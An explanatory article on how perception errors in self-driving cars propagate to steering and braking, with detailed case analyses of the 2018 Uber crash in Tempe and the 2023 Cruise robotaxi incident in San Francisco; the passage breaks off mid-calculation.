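# Perception failures in self-driving cars and how they reach steering and braking

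## How a self-driving car turns sensor data into steering and braking

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The software needs a continuously updated estimate of the car's surroundings, including where the lane goes, which objects are near, how fast they are moving, and whether the road ahead is fit to drive on. Perception is the part of the software that produces this estimate from sensor data. A perception failure is an error in the estimate that matters for driving, such as missing a pedestrian or mistaking a flooded road for a dry one. In most designs, the rest of the software has no other information about the surroundings, so the car steers and brakes according to the estimate even when it is wrong.

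A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving failed to come true, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Who is driving

People use "self-driving" for vehicles that leave very different duties to the person inside. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, lists the term as deprecated and sorts vehicles into six levels by how the human and the system divide the work. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A car with automatic emergency braking can still be Level 0, because the braking system intervenes only for a moment. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but at either level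 the driver must watch the road and respond to whatever the system fails to recognise. Both levels count as driver assistance in the broad sense, but Level 2 systems matter most here.

The standard defines systems at Level 3 and above as automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task while switched on. At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over when the system requests it, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, and the people in the car are passengers. Level 5 is the same as Level 4, but without any restriction on where or when the car can drive.

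The level describes a feature's design, regardless of what the people in the car do. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, is still the driver. Under a UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, assistance supports the driver without replacing them, and only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage from the task. So if the software misses a pedestrian, a Level 2 design relies on a human to notice, while a Level 4 design doesn't rely on anyone in the car.

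Below Level 5, every system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for, which can include road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. SAE International's standard gives the example of a system designed only for motorways in slow traffic, fair weather and with good lane markings. Level 3 and 4 systems must monitor these limits and not operate outside them, which the standard does not require at Levels 1 and 2. A car can respect a limit on fog or flooding only if its perception system detects the fog or water. Conditions also change quickly. In another of the standard's examples, a Level 3 car crosses a short stretch of faded lane lines using its map and the vehicle in front, and prompts the human to take over only when a second stretch lasts longer.

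When a trip cannot or should not continue, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a stable, stopped state. A human must bring this about at Levels 1 and 2, and usually at Level 3, while a Level 4 or 5 system must be able to do it alone. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the condition as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, and considers the term ambiguous. Stopping in a live traffic lane or on the shoulder can qualify, though the danger to the people inside differs. The UN drafts use the term "mitigated risk condition", as in a May 2026 proposal listed in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Under another drafting text on the site, the car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and may do anything from stopping in its lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

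### From sensors to a list of objects

If a person steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h, or about 45 mph), the car will reach them in two seconds at that speed. How the car responds in that time depends on its design, and few companies publish theirs in detail. One exception is the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, describes the car's system. That system was experimental and is now old, but its stages follow an order that is still standard.

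Three kinds of sensor detect the person. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return. A pulse takes about 270 billionths of a second to reach a person 40 metres away and come back. The returns form a cloud of points in space, with accurate distances but no colour. Radar does the same with radio waves and reaches further. On the Uber car, radar reached up to 180 metres and lidar somewhat over 100, but the long-range radar beam was only 20 degrees wide. The car's eleven cameras supplied colour and fine detail, and only they could read signs and traffic lights. How far away a camera can detect an object depends on the object's size and visibility.

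In the next step, detection, the software groups the points and pixels that seem to belong together into an object with a position and a size. It passes the object to the later stages, but not most of the raw data. If a person's legs and shoulders are in the image but the software does not group them into an object, the later stages have no person to respond to. The software must also merge the data from different sensors, which is called fusion. Uber's software gave some sensors priority over others and favoured the more recent observation, so a wrong reading from one sensor could override a correct one from another.

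Classification gives each object a label. Uber's car had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", for anything unknown. A label leaves out details such as which way a person is looking and whether they are pushing a pram. If the software passes on only the most likely label, it also leaves out how close in probability the second most likely label was.

A single detection doesn't show how fast or in which direction a person is moving, so tracking links detections over time. If the software measures the person's position twice, a tenth of a second apart, and each measurement is off by up to 10 centimetres, the calculated speed can be wrong by 2 metres per second, which is more than walking pace. The error shrinks over ten or twenty measurements, so tracking passes on a smoothed position, speed and heading, and drops sudden jumps as noise. Some of those jumps are real movements,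 such as when a person breaks into a run and the first few measurements look much like errors.

### From objects to the brakes

Prediction estimates where each tracked object will go. Uber's software combined the object's history with a typical goal for its label. It gave an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but could still predict a crossing from their measured speed if the label stayed "pedestrian" throughout. When a label changed, the software discarded the object's history. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path, so it would not predict that a person at the kerb with that label would cross.

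The planner uses the predicted paths of nearby objects to choose a path and speed for the car. The planner in Uber's car started with a route mapped beforehand and adjusted it whenever an object's predicted path crossed the car's. It made changes gradually where it could, for comfort and because sudden manoeuvres carry their own risks. The controller then converts the plan into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. It receives only a path and speed to follow, with no information about people on the road, so even a working controller will carry out a plan that wrongly assumes the road is empty.

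Some designs replace these hand-overs with an end-to-end system, a single trained network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or even the control commands. The network doesn't have to assign the person one of four labels, so a turned head or a raised hand can in principle influence the path directly. But engineers may also have no label or predicted path to look up afterwards. Research on how errors travel through the system still mostly assumes the modular chain. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, treats that chain as the standard architecture and leaves out end-to-end driving as unusual.

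Some cars on the road already use end-to-end networks, although outsiders have to rely largely on what companies disclose. Tesla says the city-driving part of its Full Self-Driving software, a driver-assistance product, has been a single end-to-end network since version 12, released in early 2024. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has described a mixed design in which large trained models still produce explicit objects and road features. End-to-end and modular designs are now harder to tell apart, and a network trained as one piece can have readable intermediate outputs.

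### How perception goes wrong

Six basic errors cover most of what can happen to the person at the kerb.

| Error | What the estimate contains | Likely effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No person at all | It drives on |
| Phantom object | Something that does not exist | It brakes for nothing, and the car behind may hit it |
| Wrong label | The person, listed as a vehicle or as unknown | It plans for the wrong kind of movement |
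| Wrong position or speed | The person, but a metre to the side or standing still | It passes too close or brakes too late |
| Late detection | The person, correctly, but only at 20 metres | It brakes hard and may still collide |
| Misplaced confidence | A wrong or empty scene, marked as certain | It neither slows down nor calls for help |

One perception failure often leads to another, as when a wrong label produces a wrong predicted speed. If engineers require stronger evidence before the software accepts an object, it will report fewer phantom objects but miss more real ones. Misplaced confidence is the hardest failure to catch, because the planner cannot distinguish a blinded camera's empty scene from an empty road.

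Fusion or tracking will often remove a false object that appears in one sensor at one instant, so not every error reaches the brakes. But Zhang and colleagues point out that later stages can also enlarge an error. Tracking can fill the gaps in an intermittent false detection, making it continuous. Prediction can then extend it forward in time, so that a ghost vehicle at medium distance becomes a conflict close to the car and triggers hard braking. They study deliberate deception of sensors, but accidental errors pass through the same modules.

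The effect of a perception error also depends on how the error behaves over time. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random switching, such as when the car loses an object behind a parked van and then detects it again; noise, which scatters around the true value; and bias, which stays off to one side. Noise tends to average out, but bias does not. Even a small error can build up because the car's own movement changes what its sensors record next. Engineers can describe such errors statistically in a perception error model, which replaces the real perception software in calculations.

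Perception failures sometimes come from broken equipment. A radar unit can fail, for example, and a Level 3 car that detects the fault can slow down and ask the human to take over. Often, though, every part works as its makers intended but the design can't handle the situation, which is called a functional insufficiency. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash, and NTSB investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. SAE's definition of a system failure also excludes passing lapses of a Level 1 or 2 system that come from its inherent design limits. A broken part can trigger a fault message, but a functional insufficiency usually doesn't, because the system still passes its own internal checks.

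Reliability and explainability are also easy to confuse. Reliability is how often the system is right, and explainability is whether anyone can say why it acted as it did. The Uber car was unreliable but fairly explainable, since investigators could use its logs to follow the labels it assigned almost moment by moment. A large trained network may be right far more often but leave much less of a record to examine, even if some newer models write out reasons in words. Yan and colleagues add that engineers train most such models as black boxes and check them on limited data, which makes it hard to judge how the models will handle unfamiliar situations. A good record on ordinary roads doesn't establish that a model will handle other conditions well.

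### What a second costs

Late detection has a price in metres. The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, the second the distance covered while braking. Take 20 m/s and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the most that Uber's system would command by itself. Braking alone takes 400/14, or 28.6 metres. With a delay of half a second the car travels another 10 metres first and stops after 38.6, just short of the person 40 metres away.

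If the delay is one second longer, the total stopping distance becomes 58.6 metres. The car covers 30 metres before it starts to brake, which leaves only 10 metres for braking. Instead of stopping in time, it hits the person at about 16 m/s (58 km/h), four fifths of its original speed. On a slippery road that allows only half the deceleration, the braking distance alone doubles to 57 metres, so faster perception could not prevent the collision at the same initial speed.

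The formula also slightly underestimates stopping distance, because it assumes that the car reaches full braking immediately. Uber's software treated any braking that had to build up faster than 5 m/s³ as an emergency. A car that keeps to that limit needs 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and from 20 m/s it stops in about 42 metres even if it starts braking without delay. Each check the perception system makes before it accepts an object as real adds to that distance. At this speed, waiting half a second for an object's label to stabilise adds 10 metres.

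## Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4, but it was still in development, so a human operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take control in an emergency. This duty was much like that of a driver using Level 2 assistance.

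The road was dry and the street lights were on. The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the speed limit. The car could have stopped from that speed in roughly 42 metres, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking, but it hit her at 39 mph.

### The sequence of labels

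The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from the car's data and a playback of its sensor output.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
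| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

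The car slowed slightly shortly before impact, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Some accounts of the crash give different figures because they rely on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* from May 2018, which put the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact instead of 1.2.

### Why the predicted path missed the car's lane

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right. Judging by the lane widths, she was walking at about 1.6 metres per second. In the three seconds between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label, she came nearly five metres closer to the car's lane. A line through her successive positions would have crossed the car's path. The sensors had detected those positions, but each time the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier ones to predict her path.

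At 4.2 seconds before impact, the label switched from "other" to "vehicle". The software then treated Herzberg as a new object with no history, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. By 3.9 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the software to have some history, but Herzberg had moved only about half a metre. The software combined this short history with a vehicle's usual goal and predicted that she would travel along the left lane beside the car. A tenth of a second later, the label began switching again, and each switch erased the history.

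For more than two seconds, the system's predictions alternated between an object standing still in the next lane and one moving parallel to the car. Neither prediction put the object in the car's path, so the planner did not slow the car. The system made the same two predictions after it changed the label to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label went back to "other". Herzberg was now partly in the car's lane, so the planner had to account for her. The software still treated her as a stationary object, and the planner prepared to steer around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds she had blocked the planned path.

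The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB gives two explanations that don't quite agree. In its account of the data, it blames the lack of a crosswalk, because the design made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. In its analysis, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* follows the first explanation, reporting that the system could recognise pedestrians only near a crosswalk. That claim is hard to reconcile with the prediction rules, which did allow for a mid-block crossing by someone consistently labelled a pedestrian. It seems more likely that she was hard to classify, because it was night, she was pushing a bicycle, and she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before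 impact.

Some safety engineers thought the design relied too much on labels. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, suggested that a car needs only two classes of object, those it must not hit and those it can safely hit, such as blown snow or a plastic bag. Peter Ladkin, to whom he was replying, pointed out that a system that restarts an object's trajectory each time the label changes cannot tell that the object is on a collision course without first settling what it is. Both relied on a press account published before the final report, but the NTSB's data support Ladkin's point. Driscoll's proposal goes further than the case requires, because the software could have kept its labels and still kept a record of the object's earlier positions. Labels help when there is little movement to measure, as with a person standing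 at the kerb who may be about to step off.

### From the wrong path to the brakes

The software placed Herzberg in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding a collision would by then have taken more braking than the limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ allowed, so the system treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it withheld braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the suppression began.

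If the hazard was still there after a second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow down gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake at full strength merely to make a collision less severe.

Together, these rules made an automatic stop unlikely. A situation counted as an emergency only if it already needed more braking than the system was allowed to use, and a second later the car would be closer and need even more. Unless the obstacle moved away, the car found a way around it or the software revised its estimate, the system would only issue an alert and slow the car gently.

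Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact with 1.2 seconds left, and stopping in that distance would have required steady braking at 8.4 m/s². That was above Uber's limit but within the car's ability, since Tempe police found that it could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. When the suppression ended, the car was about 3.5 metres from the point of impact, and stopping would have required braking at roughly 46 m/s², which no road car can do. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the slowdown had begun before the operator grabbed the wheel.

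The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were also off. According to the final report, Uber switched them off because the Volvo radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, which risked misread signals, and because the brake module could not prioritise commands from two systems. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled the Volvo system to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour, but in the preliminary report Uber gave that reason for a different decision, which was not to allow emergency manoeuvres under computer control.

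### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because it was worried about false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that isn't there and the car makes an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. Ladkin, though critical of the rest of the design, accepted that this had sound technical reasons. A car that brakes hard where human drivers would not is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking, so the figure doesn't establish that false alarms caused them.

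The basic trade-off fits in one line. Let p be the probability that a detected hazard is real, M the harm done by failing to brake for a real one, and F the harm done by braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when

p·M > (1 − p)·F, or equivalently p > F/(F + M)

If hitting a pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake even when the chance of a real hazard is only about one in a thousand. Most of the hard stops made under this rule will be needless, because real emergencies are rare. Uber's fleet had driven the route of the fatal crash about 50,000 times. If the software had falsely detected an emergency on one trip in a hundred (an invented rate, for illustration), it would have caused 500 needless hard stops.

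Many false detections disappear within a fraction of a second, while a real pedestrian remains, so if the car waits a second before acting, a hazard it still detects is much more likely to be real. But at 43 mph the car travels 19 metres in that second. Waiting is safe only if something else can stop the car in the meantime, and Uber relied on the operator for that.

The same reasoning does not justify the rule against braking hard once a collision had become unavoidable, because by then the system had spent a second checking the hazard and the risk of a false alarm was at its lowest. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a developmental system. It objected to combining that suppression with a rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash, which removed another layer of protection.

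### What the lost second cost

How much difference braking would have made can be estimated from the recorded speeds. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Averaging the speeds between data points puts it 22.3 metres from the point of impact. With an immediate deceleration of 7 m/s², the impact speed follows from

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60

which gives 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph. A crash at that speed has only a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph.

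Uber's system could not brake like that because its deceleration could increase at only 5 m/s³. Starting from no braking, the speed after t seconds is 19.3 − 2.5t² and the distance covered is 19.3t − 0.83t³. The car covers the 22.3 metres in 1.24 seconds, before the braking reaches full strength, and is then still travelling at 15.5 m/s, or about 35 mph. The table shows four other cases.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
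|---|---|
| As recorded | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² at once, but only after the one-second wait | 37 mph (60 km/h) |
| From 1.2 s before impact, building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| From 1.2 s before impact, building up at 20 m/s³ to 7 m/s² | 23 mph (37 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² at once from 1.2 s before impact | 17 mph (28 km/h) |
| 9 m/s² at once from 1.2 s before impact | Stops 1 to 2 metres short |

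These calculations assume that the brakes respond to a command without delay, which makes the results too favourable in every row but the first. A lag of a tenth of a second would use up the margin in the last row. The calculations also ignore the slight braking already under way for the turn. If the build-up at 5 m/s³ starts from that level, the impact speed is nearer 30 mph than 35. Finally, they treat Herzberg as stationary. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the car would have arrived almost half a second later, and she would have walked another 0.7 metres by then, perhaps enough to clear the front of the car.

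An outside estimate from 2018 is higher. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop*, calculated that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph. His figure matches 1.3 seconds of braking at 6.5 m/s², the values in the preliminary report. But a car braking at that rate would have taken longer than 1.3 seconds to reach the pedestrian, so it would have slowed to below 24 mph.

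By the same arithmetic, Uber's system could have stopped the car within its own limits until roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. The car was then about 42 metres away, the distance it needed to stop with the gradual build-up of braking. By then the sensors had been detecting Herzberg for 3.4 seconds. A correct prediction during that time would have let the car stop without an emergency manoeuvre, so the loss of her track mattered more than the braking rules, which determined how hard the car hit her after the prediction had failed.

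### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB found that she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

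An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Four nights after the crash, police put an officer in dark clothing with a bicycle near Herzberg's path. A colleague driving the same car slowly towards the site could see the officer from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The NTSB allowed for the bend before the crash site, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane, and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding.

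The NTSB therefore concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate means to deal with automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

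The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road but left nobody else in the car to notice when the operator looked away. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the ten months to February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

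### A software crash or a supervision crash

Several separate changes would probably have prevented the crash, including an attentive operator or the use of Volvo's automatic braking, so asking what would have prevented it can't settle whether the software or the supervision was to blame. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course, where the car either missed a moving dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

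By Uber's account, better software would also have been enough. The company changed its system to keep an object's past positions when the label changes and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It then replayed the crash data through a version from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, Uber said the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers had already studied, so the result is stronger evidence that they had fixed this fault than that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

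The argument for calling it a supervision crash is that everyone involved expected the software to make mistakes. Uber was testing on the road partly to find them, and the operator's job was to keep them from hurting anyone. On this view, the failure was that the operator wasn't watching the road, since wrong labels were normal in testing. The NTSB's finding of probable cause fits this reasoning, though the board does not assign fault or legal liability.

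However, people crossing away from a crosswalk are an ordinary hazard in a city, and Uber knew this. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and the company trained them for it on a closed course with motorised dummies. Yet Uber's software assigned no goal to such pedestrians. Ladkin thought any competent hazard analysis would have caught both this gap and the loss of tracking history. People are also known to be poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails, so a design that withholds braking for a second and gives no warning needs far stronger safeguards than a rule against using phones.

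The second argument seems to explain Herzberg's death better, because it also accounts for the operator's part. Uber built software that depended on a watchful human, then removed most of what might have kept that human watchful. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". The operator still broke a rule she knew, and an attentive person in her seat would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But a finding about an operator doesn't help make driverless cars safer, because they would have no operator to catch the same errors in tracking and prediction.

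When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and added a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds. It moved its own radars to another frequency so that it could leave Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. Uber reported no increase in false alarms as a result, but it was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of what would happen at the 45 mph it had driven in Tempe.

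The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system, and that federal and Arizona authorities review companies' safety plans for road tests. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* page lists the recommendation to Uber as closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving division. It gives no closing date for the others.

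## San Francisco, 2023: a frontal collision read as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. The taxi was a modified Chevrolet Bolt run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and nobody was inside. A human driver in a Nissan had hit the woman first, thrown her into the taxi's lane and fled. She survived with serious injuries.

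Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the collision and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and Smith (2024) complains in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise blacked out so much of the analysis that even the number of cameras is missing. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the timelines from the two reports. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

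### From the crosswalk to the bumper

The taxi and the Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the taxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. The woman stepped into that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from contact with the taxi | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman starts to cross the taxi's lane |
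| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The taxi's software loses its steady track of her |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.55 metres from the point of contact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steers slightly right |
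| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi's front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | – | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It begins to pull over |
| 3.8 | – | Her body resists the movement and traction control cuts in |
| 5.8 | – | The software registers a fault from mismatched wheel speeds |
| 8.8 | 0 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi's perception worked well until the Nissan hit her. The taxi had been tracking her as a pedestrian for more than half a minute, and it kept accelerating because it correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived. She stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. She seemed to be signalling to that traffic and did not look towards the Nissan.

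At 4.8 seconds before contact, the taxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner did not account for this because it checked each path only for conflicts with the taxi's own path. It briefly moved the taxi slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because of the woman.

The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for about 1.7 seconds, during which the taxi classified and tracked her only intermittently, probably because she no longer moved like a pedestrian. Her measured speed had been 2.6 mph, but she was suddenly travelling with a car, and tracking tends to discard such jumps. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before contact, and it otherwise registered an unknown object and occupied space ahead.

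The taxi braked because it detected occupied space, a check that doesn't require a detailed label for the object. Driscoll proposed a similar scheme after the Tempe crash. But the brake command came a quarter of a second before contact and slowed the taxi by only half a mile per hour.

### Why the taxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over. According to recall documents published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the choice depended on who else was involved, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, away from moving traffic.

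The taxi correctly detected the contact. The software then worked out which side of the car had been hit by checking where its tracked objects had been just before the contact. It relied on lidar for this, but the taxi's body blocked the lidar's view of the area close to its front. The woman had landed face down, and the lidar units could detect only one of her legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the taxi. The software therefore recorded a side impact, treated it as less severe than a frontal one, and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

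Even with the side-impact error, the taxi should have stayed where it was, because the manoeuvre was supposed to end in the outermost lane and the taxi had already stopped there. But the taxi's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the taxi set off to find another. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, although by its account a correct map would probably also have kept the taxi still. Koopman adds that any map will contain errors and that a car has to be safe despite them.

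The woman's changing label made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person, including objects it could not identify. So when the car drove on, the software was already assuming that the car might have hit someone, but it had that person's location wrong.

The taxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second before dragging her, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h). By then its left front wheel had run over her, which set off the anti-lock brakes. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The lidar's blind spot explains why the software got the impact location wrong, but it doesn't fully explain why the taxi kept going while her legs were in a camera's view.

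The taxi stopped because of wheel slip. Its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the other three, and Cruise's engineers found that the software had mistaken the mismatch for a failed wheel-speed sensor. This put the taxi into a degraded state, a mode in which it drives with a fault but ends the trip early. Exponent describes the result as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the taxi took another three seconds to come to rest, with a tyre on at least one of the pedestrian's legs. Without the supposed fault, it could have driven up to 100 feet (30 metres) or a full block further while looking for a place to stop.

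Exponent found no broken part or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Technicians had fixed a problem with one of the taxi's cameras that morning by recalibrating it. Koopman therefore classes the failure as a functional insufficiency. A check for broken parts limited the harm, even though no parts were broken.

Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, but it is one of the worst things the software can do when a person is under the car. Whether pulling over reduces risk depends on the car's estimate of its surroundings, which is especially unreliable just after a collision. People and vehicles have moved in ways the software did not predict, and whatever the car has hit is likely to be in its sensors' blind spots. Koopman concludes that a car should not move until it has established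 where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone underneath it. A car that cannot sense the space below itself can't do this alone, so in practice it would have to stay where it is until a human has checked.

### Whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her

Exponent concluded that the first impact "may not have been avoidable", even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman. Cruise's statement on the findings said without qualification that the taxi "unavoidably struck her". But Exponent also calculated that the taxi would have stopped in time if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact. Koopman cites that figure as evidence that stopping in time was physically possible.

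She landed in the taxi's lane at that same moment, so a car that reacted only once she was there would have had no time to process what its sensors detected. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, and a car that braked in response to that impact would have had ample time. This makes Exponent's conclusion hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

Exponent's claim that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, although its reasoning slightly overstates how hard the collision was to avoid. Exponent adds a reaction time of 2 to 3 seconds to a braking time of 1.1 to 1.2 seconds and compares the total with the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. But a braking car takes longer to reach the same point, so the driver would have had more than 2.9 seconds to stop. By Exponent's own deadline for braking, a driver who began braking within 2.1 seconds of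 the Nissan's impact would have stopped in time. That is at the fast end of Exponent's range of reaction times, so most drivers would still have hit her, some of them at a lower speed.

Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that the taxi accelerated towards a person because its software confidently predicted she would be out of the way, but later excuses the taxi because a human could not have reacted in time. Companies promote these cars partly for their superior sensors and fast reactions, so matching a surprised human is a low standard.

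Earlier braking would have helped even without preventing the collision. Exponent did not calculate by how much, but its figures allow a rough estimate. A braking time of 1.15 seconds from 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) means an average deceleration of about 7 m/s² and a braking distance of

d = ½ × 8.2 × 1.15 ≈ 4.7 metres

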